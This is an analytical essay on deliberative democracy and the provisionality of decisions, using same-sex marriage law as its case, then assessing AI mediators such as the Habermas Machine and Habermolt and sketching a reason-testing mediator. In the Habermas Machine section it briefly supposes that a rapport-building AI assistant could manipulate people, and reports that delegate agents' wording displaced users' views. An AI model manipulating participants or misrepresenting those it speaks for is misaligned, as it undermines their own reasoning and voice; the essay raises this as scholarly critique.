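A government can say that a decision is open to challenge while making any challenge hopeless. Gutmann and Thompson explain the duty to keep decisions open more fully than they explain the institutions it requires. Writing about bioethics committees, they say that people should always be able to challenge a forum's conclusions in a later one, and they note that Jefferson favored periodic constitutional conventions. The history of marriage law suggests five things that matter in practice for keeping decisions open.

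- *A stated term or review date.* Jefferson suggested to Madison in 1789 that every law should expire after nineteen years, so that no generation would bind the next. Madison replied that the approach of each expiry would unsettle everything that depended on the law. Vermont found a milder method. Its civil union law set up a commission to study the law's effects for two years and report to the legislature, so legislators had an occasion to look again but no couple's status lapsed if they did nothing.
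- *Recorded reasons.* Massachusetts defended its ban on the grounds that it favored procreation, gave children the best setting and saved money. The *Goodridge* court answered each in writing. Anyone who wants to reverse the ruling knows which answers to attack.
- *An open forum.* There has to be somewhere to bring the challenge. A constitutional ban prevents the legislature from changing the law by an ordinary vote, and many of the state bans adopted after 2003 ruled out civil unions as well as marriage.
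- *Protected dissent.* The losers must be able to go on saying that the decision was wrong without losing their jobs or their standing as citizens. Gay Americans needed this protection for decades before religious conservatives began to ask for it.
- *A low cost of reversal.* The more people have built on a decision, the more harm its reversal does. Governments can reduce the harm by changing the rule only for the future. After California's referendum, the state's supreme court upheld the ban on new marriages but left the 18,000 existing ones intact.

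The ease of reversal conflicts with what couples want from the law. They marry partly for security, and a marriage that the next legislature could dissolve would give them little. California's solution is a reasonable compromise because it lets a later majority change the law without undoing the marriages of couples who relied on the earlier one, though it doesn't help couples who had planned to marry but hadn't yet done so.

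### Irreversible decisions and the cost of waiting

Some decisions cannot be reversed. Gutmann and Thompson say that reappraising the attack on Iraq can still lead to different choices later, for example about the reconstruction or at the next election. This is true, but this kind of provisionality offers little to people who have already lost everything.

An irreversible decision undermines both of their reasons. The losers have less reason to accept it because they have no chance to reverse it, and any mistake is permanent. This suggests that such a decision needs a stronger justification beforehand. The political theorist Elisabeth Ellis, who builds a theory of provisional politics on Kant, argues that citizens should always leave open the possibility of reaching a rightful condition later. This rule counts heavily against choices that destroy the means of correcting them. *Political Theory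 in a Provisional Mode* criticises her Kantian conception and proposes one drawn from the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, though it starts from the same premise, that uncertainty and disagreement make policies, institutions and ideals provisional.

A government that waits because it is in doubt is still making a decision, and the losses from waiting can be as final as those from acting. When Thea Spyer died in 2009, the federal government did not recognise her marriage to Edith Windsor, who had to pay $363,053 in estate tax. Windsor sued, won in the Supreme Court in 2013, and got the money back. James Obergefell married John Arthur in July 2013, when Arthur was dying, but under Ohio law the death certificate could not name Obergefell as the surviving spouse. A court could correct a certificate, but nobody could make up for Janice Langbehn's loss in the same way. According to her lawsuit,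 a Miami hospital kept her from her partner, Lisa Pond, for most of the hours in which Pond lay dying in 2007.

Roberts would have let the argument continue state by state. Had it gone on for another ten years, some couples would have died before their state recognised same-sex unions. A state that recognises these unions can stop recognising new ones if it later concludes that it was wrong, but a state that refuses cannot later marry couples who have died in the meantime. This asymmetry is a good reason to grant at least legal equality while the argument continues.

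Opponents can answer that changing the law changes how people understand marriage, and that no later statute will restore the old understanding. They are probably right that the law influences opinion. But they could still try to change opinion back by argument, whereas Langbehn had no way to reverse the loss. This asymmetry will not decide every case. In the abortion dispute, for example, each side thinks the other's policy causes irreversible losses while people deliberate.

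### Whether reciprocity is exempt

If every principle is provisional, then so is reciprocity, and citizens might one day reject the principle that requires them to listen to one another. If reciprocity is exempt, the theory has a fixed foundation, like the first-order theories it is meant to improve on.

Gutmann and Thompson begin their answer by noting that people can use reciprocity to criticise conclusions drawn from it. The political theorist William Galston used it to criticise their verdict against the Tennessee parents. He imagined the parents saying that anyone who shared their beliefs would want the same accommodation for his own child, and that they would readily grant it if the roles were reversed. Gutmann and Thompson call this a better argument than any the parents or their supporters made. They still side with the school, but say the argument would have more force before a school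 board than in court. A board could use its discretion to look for another way to teach the same civic ideas, whereas a court-ordered exemption would let parents withdraw their children from any required public programme, however reasonable.

People can also challenge the practice of deliberation. Someone might argue that self-interested bargaining produces better terms for everyone. Gutmann and Thompson would accept bargaining in place of deliberation if the actual consequences of bargaining could be justified to the people it binds. The argument for bargaining would still be a moral one that appeals to reciprocity.

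They do set a limit, rejecting "not only provisionally" any theory that bases politics on power alone. They argue that a theorist who gives up on mutual justification can address only people who already agree with him, and so do not need to listen, or unreasonable people, who have no reason to. Yet at the end of the same article they write that someone could challenge all their principles together, including reciprocity, by proposing a different moral basis for judging disagreements. They think no theory has yet supplied one, but they accept that deliberative democracy could itself be replaced.

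These passages are consistent if the only thing exempt from revision is the demand that binding decisions have some moral justification that the people bound by them could accept. Reciprocity, as Gutmann and Thompson formulate it, would then be the best current account of that demand, and a better account could replace it. The objection is therefore partly right, because the demand itself is exempt. But the demand is minimal, and a critic who offers reasons against it is already complying with it. Gutmann and Thompson would do better to acknowledge this exemption than to describe every principle as provisional.

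### A line that can move

Thomassen (2011), in *Deliberative Democracy and Provisionality*, makes the deeper objection that provisionality has consequences Gutmann and Thompson do not admit, because it unsettles the distinctions on which their theory rests. They try to limit these effects by separating deliberative disagreements from nondeliberative ones. Thomassen thinks they can maintain this separation only by suppressing contingency and disagreement, which were part of the reason for introducing provisionality.

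He takes his approach from Derrida's idea of "democracy to come", which *Democracy in a Provisional Key* (2022) explains as a question that has only provisional answers. Derrida does not mean a future state that people might someday reach. If what counts as democratic is itself in dispute, citizens have no independent standard for deciding which positions lie outside democracy. If they exclude the enemies of democracy, they narrow the pluralism they meant to protect, but if they admit them, they may lose it.

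Gutmann and Thompson's treatment of homosexuality supports Thomassen to some extent. In the 2004 chapter, they argue that a democracy should respond to a call to exclude homosexuals from various associations by simply confirming its commitment to nondiscrimination. A page later, they say that reasonable people will continue to differ over the freedom of private associations to discriminate. The two passages can be reconciled, since defending a club's freedom to exclude people is not the same as wanting it to exclude anyone, but the line between them is fine, and it has also moved. In 2004 Gutmann and Thompson treated the name "marriage" as something on which reasonable citizens would differ, although the Massachusetts court had by then ruled that withholding the name was itself discrimination.

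People can distinguish reasonable positions from unreasonable ones even if the line between them moves. Derrida also thought that people cannot avoid making decisions and distinctions, according to *Deconstruction as/of Method*, a draft chapter on his approach. In his view, they cannot decide just by applying a rule, and the doubt remains after they have decided. Gutmann and Thompson could accept most of this. They could say that classifying a dispute as nondeliberative is another provisional judgement, which needs reasons and may be wrong. But then they could no longer use the classification to end an argument. Anyone who calls a position unreasonable would have to be ready to show again, when challenged, that it is, which is easy to do for segregation.

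In *The Provisionality of Deliberative Democracy*, Imbrisevic objects that provisionality hides a moral gap between deliberating and deciding. A government has to act even against considerable opposition, and it then claims that its act is morally justified. Telling opponents that they may try again later does not give them the justification they lacked. This is a good point about how governments talk, but Gutmann and Thompson say that deliberation aims at a justifiable decision without presupposing that the decision will be justified, so they can admit the gap. A same-sex couple in Ohio in 2013 lived under a law that nobody had adequately justified to them, and the law was no less unjust because it was provisional.

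Imbrisevic also doubts Gutmann and Thompson's hope that deliberation can gradually remove its own biases. The record is mixed here too. Legislators in Massachusetts and Vermont corrected themselves after seeing how the new laws worked. But lawsuits had forced both legislatures to take up the question, and voters in about thirty states used open and lawful procedures to make the bias harder to remove.

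### Losing a right the same way

If same-sex couples won marriage because the old rule was open to challenge, others can challenge the new rule too. The possibility of revision helps the losing side accept a decision, but it also threatens the people who won. More than 800,000 same-sex couples in the United States are married, and they may worry that the decision their marriages depend on is provisional.

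Gutmann and Thompson reply that a revision has to meet the same standard as the original decision. Anyone who wants to take marriage away from same-sex couples owes them a reason that people seeking fair terms could accept. By that standard, repealing same-sex marriage is harder to justify than introducing it. Same-sex couples could explain how the old rule harmed them, while most of the people who would repeal the new one have trouble naming any harm it does them, apart from the disputes over religious objectors, which legislators can settle with exemptions.

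This shows that a repeal would probably be unjustified, but it could still happen. More than half the states have bans on their books that could come back into force if the Supreme Court overruled *Obergefell*. A couple in one of those states could still marry elsewhere, and the Respect for Marriage Act would require their own state to recognise the marriage, unless Congress repealed the Act as well.

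The alternative is to place such rights beyond revision, but people do not always entrench the right decision. In 2006, Virginia's voters put a ban on same-sex marriage into the state constitution, with 57 percent in favor. To remove the ban, the legislature had to pass an amendment twice, with an election in between, and voters will decide on the amendment in November 2026.

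## The Habermas Machine: an AI mediator that seeks endorsement

The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator, a system that drafts statements from the views of a group's members to help them decide. The people who will vote on a statement can criticise it, and the system then redrafts it. Virginia's voters, by contrast, can only accept or reject an amendment that their legislators wrote. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how they built the system at Google DeepMind and tested it on people in the United Kingdom.

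The developers named the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas because, on their reading, he held that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Their article on it appeared in *Science* in October 2024, and deliberative theorists criticised it the following year. Several of the developers considered the machine's role in democracy in a January 2026 paper. In May 2026 one of them, Michiel Bakker, and four others reported on Habermolt, a website where AI agents deliberate in people's place.

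### From opinions to a statement

A group of about five people takes up a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members never speak to one another. The process has six steps:

1. Each member privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually with a justification.
2. A large language model, a program that produces text after training on a great deal of it, drafts sixteen candidate statements for the group.
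3. A smaller model predicts, from each member's opinion, how that member would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4, so that members have several winners to compare.
5. Members rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's choice.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the chosen statement. The system drafts revised statements that take account of the critiques, members rank those, and then they choose between the best first draft and the best revision.

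Each question takes about fifteen minutes. The developers trained the drafting model on statements that earlier participants rated highly, and the predicting model mainly on those participants' rankings.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares statements in pairs. Suppose two members want to lower the voting age for all elections, two want to keep it at 18, and the fifth wants to lower it for local elections only, which is the second choice of the other four. The local-elections statement then beats each rival by three votes to two, although only one member ranks it first. If the pairwise results form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method compares the strongest chains of wins. It also prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote.

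The votes in step 4 are only predictions. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) contrasts this with systems that ask people for their preferences directly. Members cast their own votes in step 5, but only on a shortlist that the predictions produced.

### What the experiments found

In all, 5,734 people took part. The researchers measured division on a question by subtracting the minority's share of the group from the majority's, so a group split four to one scores 60 points and a group split three to two scores 20.

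| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human mediators | 439 in 75 groups | The system's statement and one by a group member acting as mediator | Members preferred the system's statement 56 percent of the time |
| Main experiments | 1,692 in 349 groups | First drafts and revisions; members' positions before and after | Members preferred the revision 64 to 68 percent of the time; agreement rose by about eight points |
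| Critiques left out | 245 in 50 groups | Revisions made with and without the members' critiques | Members ranked the revisions that used critiques higher |
| Opinions only | 372 in 75 groups | Positions before and after members read and rated one another's opinions | Agreement did not change |
| Citizens' assembly | 200, chosen to represent the UK population | Positions before and after on nine questions | Agreement rose again |

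The system's result against human mediators is respectable but modest. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, not professionals, and this experiment had no critique round. The system's statements averaged 126 words against the mediators' 105, but group members still agreed more with the system's statements after the researchers allowed for length. Outside raters found the system's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view. The article's opening summary also reports higher ratings for perceived fairness. But when the raters judged whether a statement summarised the opinions fairly, or included the minority's view, they saw no difference between the system's statements and the mediators'.

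The average rise in agreement, eight points, is easy to overestimate. When one member of a group split three to two changes sides, the score rises by 40 points, so the average is equivalent to one such change in every five discussions. Members said they had moved closer to the group in 30 percent of the discussions and had not changed their view in 60 percent. Views converged to a similar degree in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that private mediation produces the effect whether the mediator is a person or a computer.

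The researchers conclude that mediation reduces division more than exposure to other people's views does. Their evidence supports this, but people in the comparison group could only read and rate opinions, not reply to them, so the experiment shows little about what happens when people argue.

The researchers measured how much weight minorities received by having another language model place each opinion and statement on a scale from disagreement to agreement. Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first drafts and 0.36 in the revisions, so the critiques pulled the text towards them. But members' own views moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 percent of the discussions that began with a disagreement, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent. These weights also reflect only which way a text leans, so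 a revision can move towards the minority by softening a demand without answering the minority's argument.

The citizens' assembly met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in spring 2023, without the expert evidence such assemblies usually hear. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. Evidence of a shift was weaker on national pride, the minimum wage and net zero emissions, and views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements caused the shifts. But every group used the system, so the trial can't show how far opinion would have moved if people had simply thought the questions over.

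### Agreement in place of argument

The most detailed criticism comes from the political theorist Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025). He argues that the system replaces argument between people with a search for statements they will agree to. Members write and rank alone, and if they change their minds, it is because an algorithm has found a text they are likely to accept, not because a fellow citizen has persuaded them. He thinks deliberation should help people reflect on what their preferences ought to be, whereas the system looks for the statement that best satisfies the preferences they already have.

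Gutmann and Thompson make much the same complaint about aggregative conceptions of democracy, and it mostly applies here. But Palomo Hernández also calls the system's idea of fairness utilitarian, relying on a 2022 predecessor that chose the statement with the highest average predicted agreement. The 2024 version still ranks statements by preference, but it compares rankings in pairs instead of adding up degrees of satisfaction, so a member can no longer gain influence just by feeling more strongly than the others.

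The system does receive reasons, since most opinions include a justification. The experiment that left out the critiques shows that what members write in them affects the result. Members also rated the quality of each statement's argument, whatever their own view, and the developers used these ratings in training. But a critique that gives a reason and one that only expresses dislike affect the outcome in the same way, by changing what members are likely to rank highly. For example, the system has no rule for treating one member's argument that people who pay tax at 16 should have a vote differently from another's complaint that teenagers annoy him.

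The members also do not justify anything to one another. A member whose argument disappears from the revised statement does not learn who rejected it or why, and the others never have to answer it. A mediator could perhaps serve reciprocity without a meeting by carrying each side's reasons to the other, and a good group statement does convey some of those reasons. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) concludes from several critiques that participants must be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents their contributions. Habermas Machine participants can contest the statement but cannot trace how the machine treated their opinions.

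### A bad reason with enough votes

The system could select a statement whose reason fails the reciprocity test. Suppose five white residents of Jackson, Mississippi, had used it to discuss the city's swimming pools, and four had written that they would rather close the pools than share them with Black neighbours. A statement giving that reason might have come first in both the predicted and the actual rankings. Ratings of argument quality would not have prevented this, because the same people supply them. The developers removed discussion questions that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments, and many language models avoid openly racist text, but neither precaution tests whether the people bound by a decision could accept the reason for it.

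A politer result would be no better. The drafting model searches for wording that many members will endorse, so it might keep the conclusion that the pools should close and justify it by the cost of repairs. The group could then have a pretext without anyone intending to deceive, whereas Jackson's officials had to invent theirs.

The Black residents in this example are also moral constituents, but they are not in the group. The same problem arose in a milder form in the citizens' assembly, whose members represented the British population in age, sex, ethnicity, class and region. A change in the asylum rules would bind people who hoped to seek asylum in Britain, but a sample of British residents could not include those still abroad. Human assemblies have this defect too, but their members can at least question a witness who speaks for the absent, whereas the online assembly heard no witnesses.

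### What a high ranking shows

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) calls the *Science* result "underdetermined" rather than wrong, because the result rests on how participants ranked statements rather than on deliberation between them. A statement may rank highly because it gives a good reason, is well written, or is vague enough for everyone to read differently.

Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, which may also have led them to trust the statements for the wrong reason. In a letter to *Science*, the political philosophers Joshua Cohen (one of the founders of deliberative theory) and Henrik Kugelberg ask whether this knowledge made the statements seem objective. According to the summary in MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they suggest that people may misunderstand design choices such as the ranking method, and they call for research into how such perceptions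 affect the outcome. The objection matters for publicity, because people who defer to a process they misunderstand have not examined the reasons for its result.

Palomo Hernández also argues that the system cannot end in disagreement and that it treats its final statement as closed to debate. He points out that Habermas himself regards every outcome of deliberation as fallible. He reads Habermas as saying that people must be open to agreement to argue properly, but that argument does not have to end in agreement.

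The developers had partly anticipated the first charge. They wrote in 2024 that a statement can reflect a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a "settled disagreement". Their paper *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) says that a statement may report that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. It adds that the system's statements are proposals, which people may criticise, revise or reject, and that the system should not produce binding policies on its own.

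This is a good reply about what such a system could do, but the tested version always returned a winner, and its developers trained and judged it largely by endorsement. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) offers a different standard, a checklist for assessing whether people justify their claims and whether they recognise their disagreements as legitimate. The paper also lists deliberative disagreement among the possible results.

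The reply to the second charge also only partly succeeds. Members can criticise a first draft, and nothing in the design prevents more rounds. But provisionality concerns what happens after a decision takes effect, and the experiments produced no binding decisions. If a council adopted one of these statements, anyone who later challenged it would need to know which arguments had been rejected in its favour. A text of about 126 words has little room for those arguments, so the council would also have to keep the opinions and critiques.

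### Participation, equality and quality

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues ask whether AI mediation could ease what James Fishkin, the inventor of the Deliberative Poll, calls a trilemma. The three democratic goals are for everyone to take part, every voice to count equally, and people to think carefully, but most institutions achieve only two. A mass vote lacks careful thought, a small citizens' forum lacks mass participation, and an open online discussion tends to lack equality.

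They suggest handling participation in layers. A thousand residents could form a hundred virtual tables of ten. The system would find a statement for each table, combine those statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten results. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. The *Science* experiments used groups of no more than five, so this is untested, and the paper warns that seeking endorsement from a large crowd might yield short, bland statements. Layers may also disadvantage scattered minorities. If a tenth of the residents share an objection and one of them sits at each table, the other nine people there can outvote that person, and the objection may never reach the second level.

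The paper's proposals on equality are its most important ones. Tessler and colleagues argue that developers should build explicit principles of democratic fairness into a mediator and then monitor whether it keeps to them. They identify three places for doing so:

- *Drafting.* The candidate statements should cover the range of views in the group. The 2024 version only prevented exact duplicates.
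- *Predicting.* The model should be equally accurate for everyone. Language models may do worse with people who write non-standard English, so the paper suggests showing members the predictions and letting them correct mistakes.
- *Combining.* Designers can choose the voting rule openly, and could give minorities extra weight. The 2022 predecessor could even follow a rule, named after Rawls, that considered only the most dissatisfied member.

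The paper leaves open which principles a democracy should choose. All three proposals would make the treatment of preferences fairer, which is worthwhile, but none would test the reasons behind those preferences. If the most dissatisfied member of a group is a segregationist, the rule named after Rawls works entirely in his favor. Still, a design with a definite place for principles could also include such a test, if somebody can specify one.

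The original system did very little for quality. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the system assumes participants are already informed and does not inform them. The *Science* article acknowledges that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. The 2026 paper proposes adding an assistant that answers factual questions from balanced sources and a coach that helps people put their views into words. A coach might have helped a Medicaid patient in Oregon who felt outclassed by a room full of doctors. The paper acknowledges that an assistant that builds rapport could also manipulate people.

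It also borrows directly from Gutmann and Thompson, claiming that a mediator could economise on disagreement by showing a group where its members really differ. This seems right, because citizens often argue about more than they need to. But the economy of moral disagreement governs the reasons citizens give. A mediator can suggest a less hostile reason, but the citizen still has to decide whether she believes it. The practice also applies only to reasonable opponents, and a system that looks for common ground among whatever opinions it receives does not separate reasonable opponents from unreasonable ones.

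*Computation and Deliberation* (2024), a blog post from the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues concede that trust, empathy and reciprocity, in the everyday sense of mutual goodwill, are largely absent when people never meet. They reply that private mediation spares people social pressure, and that most participants felt they had influenced the result. They add that a face-to-face meeting benefits only those who attend, while a decision may affect many more. The last point is fair, as attendance at Oregon's community forums showed.

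### Sending an agent instead

The Habermas Machine still requires people to read, write and come back. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public website that removes most of this work. An AI agent interviews each user and keeps a written memory of their views. At intervals the user chooses, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those it has enough material on. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the candidate statements and may add one of its own. The Schulze method picks the leading statement, and the site recalculates the result whenever someone joins or makes a change. Users can edit anything their agents have written, and a weekly email shows each user an action that may have misrepresented them.

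The site had hosted 140 discussions with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions when Low and colleagues wrote about it. They examined how well it represented its users, how well it combined their views, and whether users corrected it.

Opinions that agents wrote from memory resembled one another more than opinions written after an interview on the topic, with average similarities of 0.745 and 0.649 on a scale where 1 is the closest match. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words. Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive. The interview group had only 33 opinions, and some similarity may reflect real agreement, but the pattern suggests that the language model's habits were displacing the users' views. *The Deliberative Deficit* argues more generally that language models lack the variety of perspectives that gives deliberation its value.

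Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using ten discussions and two language models as judges. The site's own method did best at producing statements the agents would recognise as theirs, but those statements were vague, averaging 2.2 out of 5 for practical detail from one judge and 1.5 from the other. Asking a single model to be specific gave the most practical statements. Low and colleagues conclude that a designer has to trade recognisability against practical detail. This is plausible, since a statement that names a deadline gives people something to object to, but the evidence is weak because the judges disagreed. One predicted that the agents would prefer the specific statement to an ordinary summary in 26 percent of the clear cases, and the other predicted this in 87 percent.

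Users rarely corrected their agents. Of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site, 8 had ever revised one. A correction usually changed what the agent would write in future, but the site did not apply it to similar discussions the agent had already joined.

Delegation does not by itself violate reciprocity. Gutmann and Thompson expect representatives to do much of a democracy's deliberating. A citizen who lets a lawyer draft her letter still gives the reasons in it if she reads and signs it, and a Habermolt user can adopt his agent's reasons in the same way. Some of the 83 who never revised an opinion may have read and approved what their agents wrote, but we can't tell from the figures. Civic integrity requires people to state a position because they hold it, and a person cannot do this with an opinion he has not seen.

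Citizens who bind one another should also consider the reasons they receive, and this half of the duty is harder to delegate. If an agent ranks a neighbour's argument near the bottom, its user may never learn that she made it. If he then votes for a law that binds her, he has not considered her objection, however carefully the agent processed it. Legislators can listen on voters' behalf partly because they answer publicly for their decisions, to opponents as well as supporters. Habermolt's agents are accountable only to their own users, most of whom do not check them.

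The agents do not yet exchange reasons in the full sense either. They can read one another's opinions, and they write and rank statements, but they do not argue. Low and colleagues describe direct communication between agents as a largely unexplored possibility. Even a good argument between agents could at most prepare citizens for the argument they owe one another. It would be useful if it brought a user the best objections to his view and left him to answer them.

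Low and colleagues also ask whether delegated deliberation can change the people it represents, and say that no existing platform can detect this. A user who edits an opinion may be correcting the agent's mistake or may have reconsidered after reading the group's statement. Low and colleagues suggest that the site ask the user which it was.

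## An AI mediator that would test reasons

Neither the Habermas Machine nor Habermolt checks whether the reason behind a proposal could justify it to the people it would bind. Gutmann and Thompson's principles suggest how a mediator could do this. The design described here is based on those principles but is original to this report. Nobody has tested it, and no existing system appears to do all of it.

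The mediator would work in six steps:

1. Each resident submits a claim, saying what the town should do and why.
2. The mediator applies the reciprocity test to the reason.
3. If the reason seems to fail, the mediator explains the problem and asks for a further reason.
4. If the resident offers nothing better, the mediator sets the claim aside, which means that it does not use the reason when it drafts a justification for the decision. The resident can still argue for the claim in public and vote as he likes.
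5. For each policy that still has support, the mediator drafts several rationales and shows which of the opponents' commitments each one denies.
6. Residents vote on a policy together with its rationale, and the mediator keeps a record for anyone who wants to challenge the result later.

### Six claims about Sunday

Suppose a town is deciding whether shops must close on Sundays. Six residents submit claims:

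- A churchgoer wants the shops to close because God commanded a day of rest.
- A shop assistant wants them to close because staff need a guaranteed day off.
- A father wants them to close so that families have a day together.
- A Jewish grocer, who already closes on Saturdays, opposes the rule because she would lose two days' trade when her competitors lose one.
- A hardware dealer opposes it because he earns a fifth of his income on Sundays.
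- A retired man supports it because newcomers run most of the shops that open on Sundays, and he would like them to leave.

The shop assistant's reason passes, since anyone can see why people need rest. But a law giving every worker one day off a week would provide rest without closing any shops, so the mediator asks her why the day must be the same for everyone. She answers that managers would press staff to swap their days, and that a day off is less valuable when her friends are at work. The father's reason also passes, and it strengthens hers, because the schools are closed on Sundays. A neighbour without children may give family time less weight, but he could still accept it as a reason.

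The churchgoer's reason is not accessible, so the mediator asks whether she has another that someone outside her faith could assess. She might say that her congregation cannot worship together if employers can make its members work on Sunday mornings. Anyone can assess that reason, although it supports a right to refuse Sunday shifts better than it supports closing every shop. If God's command is the only reason she will give, the mediator sets her claim aside, and it should tell her that it has not judged whether God gave the command.

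The grocer also mentions religion, but her argument does not depend on her being right about God. Her neighbours need to know only that she sincerely keeps Saturday and that the rule would make her lose twice as many days as they would. A mediator that only searched for religious words would group her with the churchgoer and miss her complaint about unequal treatment, which anyone can check.

The hardware dealer's only reason so far is that he would lose money, so the mediator asks why his neighbours should give weight to that loss. He says that his customers would turn to online sellers, who never close, and that he would have to lay off his assistant. Work and income fall under basic opportunity, so his claim now passes, though he should be ready to show his figures.

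The retired man's wish that newcomers would leave is not a reason they could accept. The mediator still asks him for another, because it may have misread him or he may have a better one. If he says that deliveries wake residents at six on Sunday mornings, that is a good reason for restricting early deliveries at every shop, but a weak one for closing shops all day. If he has nothing to add, the mediator sets his claim aside. The proposal to close the shops remains under consideration either way, because the assistant and the father have given better reasons for it.

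### One policy, three rationales

Suppose the discussion leads to a proposal that shops with employees must close on Sundays, but owners who work alone may open. Its opponents hold three commitments that the mediator has no grounds to call unreasonable. They think the town should treat all holy days alike, adults should decide how to spend their free time, and staff and employers should settle working hours between themselves. The mediator drafts three rationales for the same rule and predicts how 100 residents would rank them. The figures are invented.

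| Rationale | Opponents' commitments it denies | Number denied | Predicted first choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the town's customary day of rest, and residents should keep it | Equal treatment of holy days; free choice of leisure; private agreement on hours | 3 | 55 |
| People should spend one day a week with their families instead of shopping | Free choice of leisure; private agreement on hours | 2 | 25 |
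| Shop staff who want a shared day off cannot secure it by bargaining one at a time | Private agreement on hours | 1 | 20 |

The appeal to custom would win under the Habermas Machine's voting rule, because 55 of the 100 residents prefer it to either alternative. It also rejects the most of what opponents believe. The appeal to staff rest rejects the least, and so economises best on disagreement, but the fewest residents rank it first. The popularity of the appeal to custom does not make up for how much it rejects, since *What Deliberative Democracy Means* does not accept merely procedural reasons such as "because the majority favors the war".

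Better drafting alone would not solve the problem. Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the Habermas Machine to producing statements that people endorsed highly. A mediator that economised on disagreement would therefore have to show residents how many commitments each statement denies, next to its predicted ranking. It should leave the choice to them, because they have to believe the rationale they adopt.

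The count is crude. A designer could change it by splitting one commitment into two, so opponents should write the list themselves. Opponents may also care much more about one item than another. For the grocer, being told that her holy day matters less than Sunday may be worse than the other two denials combined.

A rationale also has to fit the rule. Unlike the argument from custom, the argument from staff rest explains why an owner who works alone may open. But residents who adopt it will have to say why waiters don't need the same day off.

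### The record

A provisional decision has to bind as well as stay open to challenge. Habermolt provides only the openness, because Low and colleagues set no automatic end to its discussions. A shopkeeper could not plan her week around a law that any edit might change, so the town needs a fixed decision with a record attached. For the Sunday rule, the record would contain:

- *Reasons.* It gives the rationale that residents adopted, and the evidence for it, such as a survey of how often shop staff now share a day off with their families.
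- *Dissents.* It gives the grocer's and the dealer's objections in their own words, each with an answer from the winning side.
- *Review date.* The town looks at the rule again after two years, and the rule stays in force during the review.
- *Grounds for reopening.* A resident can ask for an earlier review if staff turn out to have no more shared time off than before, if shops that also close on Saturdays start to fail, or if it emerges that the town did not hear from people the rule binds.
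- *Appeals.* The record lists every claim the mediator set aside, with the question it asked, the resident's answer and the condition the claim failed. The resident can appeal before the vote to a panel of townspeople drawn by lot, who read the original words as well as the mediator's summary. If the panel upholds an appeal after the vote, that is a further ground for reopening.

### What the Discourse Quality Index scores

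The second step is the hardest to automate. Researchers have come closest to it with the Discourse Quality Index, which Jürg Steiner and colleagues applied to parliamentary debates. Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Political Deliberation*, based the index on Habermas's theory of discourse. Coders look for the demands in each speech and score only the parts that contain them, using seven categories:

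- *Participation* records whether the speaker could speak without disruption.
- *Level of justification* is 0 for no reason, 1 for a reason without a clear link to the demand, 2 for one complete link, and 3 for two or more complete justifications.
- *Content of justification* records whether the speaker appeals to a group's interest, to the greatest good of the greatest number, to the needs of the least advantaged, or to none of these.
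- *Respect* has three separate scores, for the groups a policy would help, for other people's demands and for counterarguments.
- *Constructive politics* records whether the speaker looks for a compromise.

Steenbergen and his co-authors left out sincerity, because coders cannot observe what a speaker really wants.

A high score does not show that a claim meets the principle of reciprocity. The churchgoer scores 2 for justification if she says that Sunday trading offends God and that God punishes towns that offend him. The retired man could score 3 with two complete arguments for driving the newcomers out. The original score for respect towards groups might miss his contempt, because it covers the groups a policy would help, and he does not want to help the newcomers.

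The grocer, meanwhile, is coded as appealing to group interest because she speaks for people who keep Saturday. *From DQI to C-DQI* (Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of the index for language models, in which such an appeal gets the lowest score for content unless she also appeals to the common good. The instructions also tell the model not to judge whether an argument is true or persuasive, whereas reciprocity requires at least that factual claims be plausible.

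A mediator that excluded some reasons would also need a minimum standard for the reasons it accepted. Bächtiger and Lindell note that research on deliberation has not established threshold values for high and low quality.

### How well models apply it

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, had a language model score more than 10,000 messages from online discussions of American policy, using a version of the index slightly adapted for chat. Three people then scored each message in a sample of 108. The correlation between their consensus and the model's scores was 0.70 for the total and 0.74 for the level of justification, where 1 would be a perfect match.

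The model and the people gave the same score for respect towards groups 73 percent of the time, but the correlation between their scores was only 0.05. Li and colleagues found a similar, smaller gap between agreement and correlation when they compared two models, and explain that most messages receive the same score in this category. A model can therefore match people often without recognising the exceptions, which matter most for a mediator because they include the rare message that disparages a group.

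Shizgal and colleagues had six models score 100 transcripts of committee meetings in the Israeli parliament. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two studies give opposite pictures of which category is easier to judge:

| Comparison | Measure | Level of justification | Respect for groups |
|---|---|---|---|
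| One model and human raters, American chat messages | Correlation | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Two models, American chat messages | Correlation | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Six models, Israeli committee meetings | Alpha | 0.08 | 0.60 |

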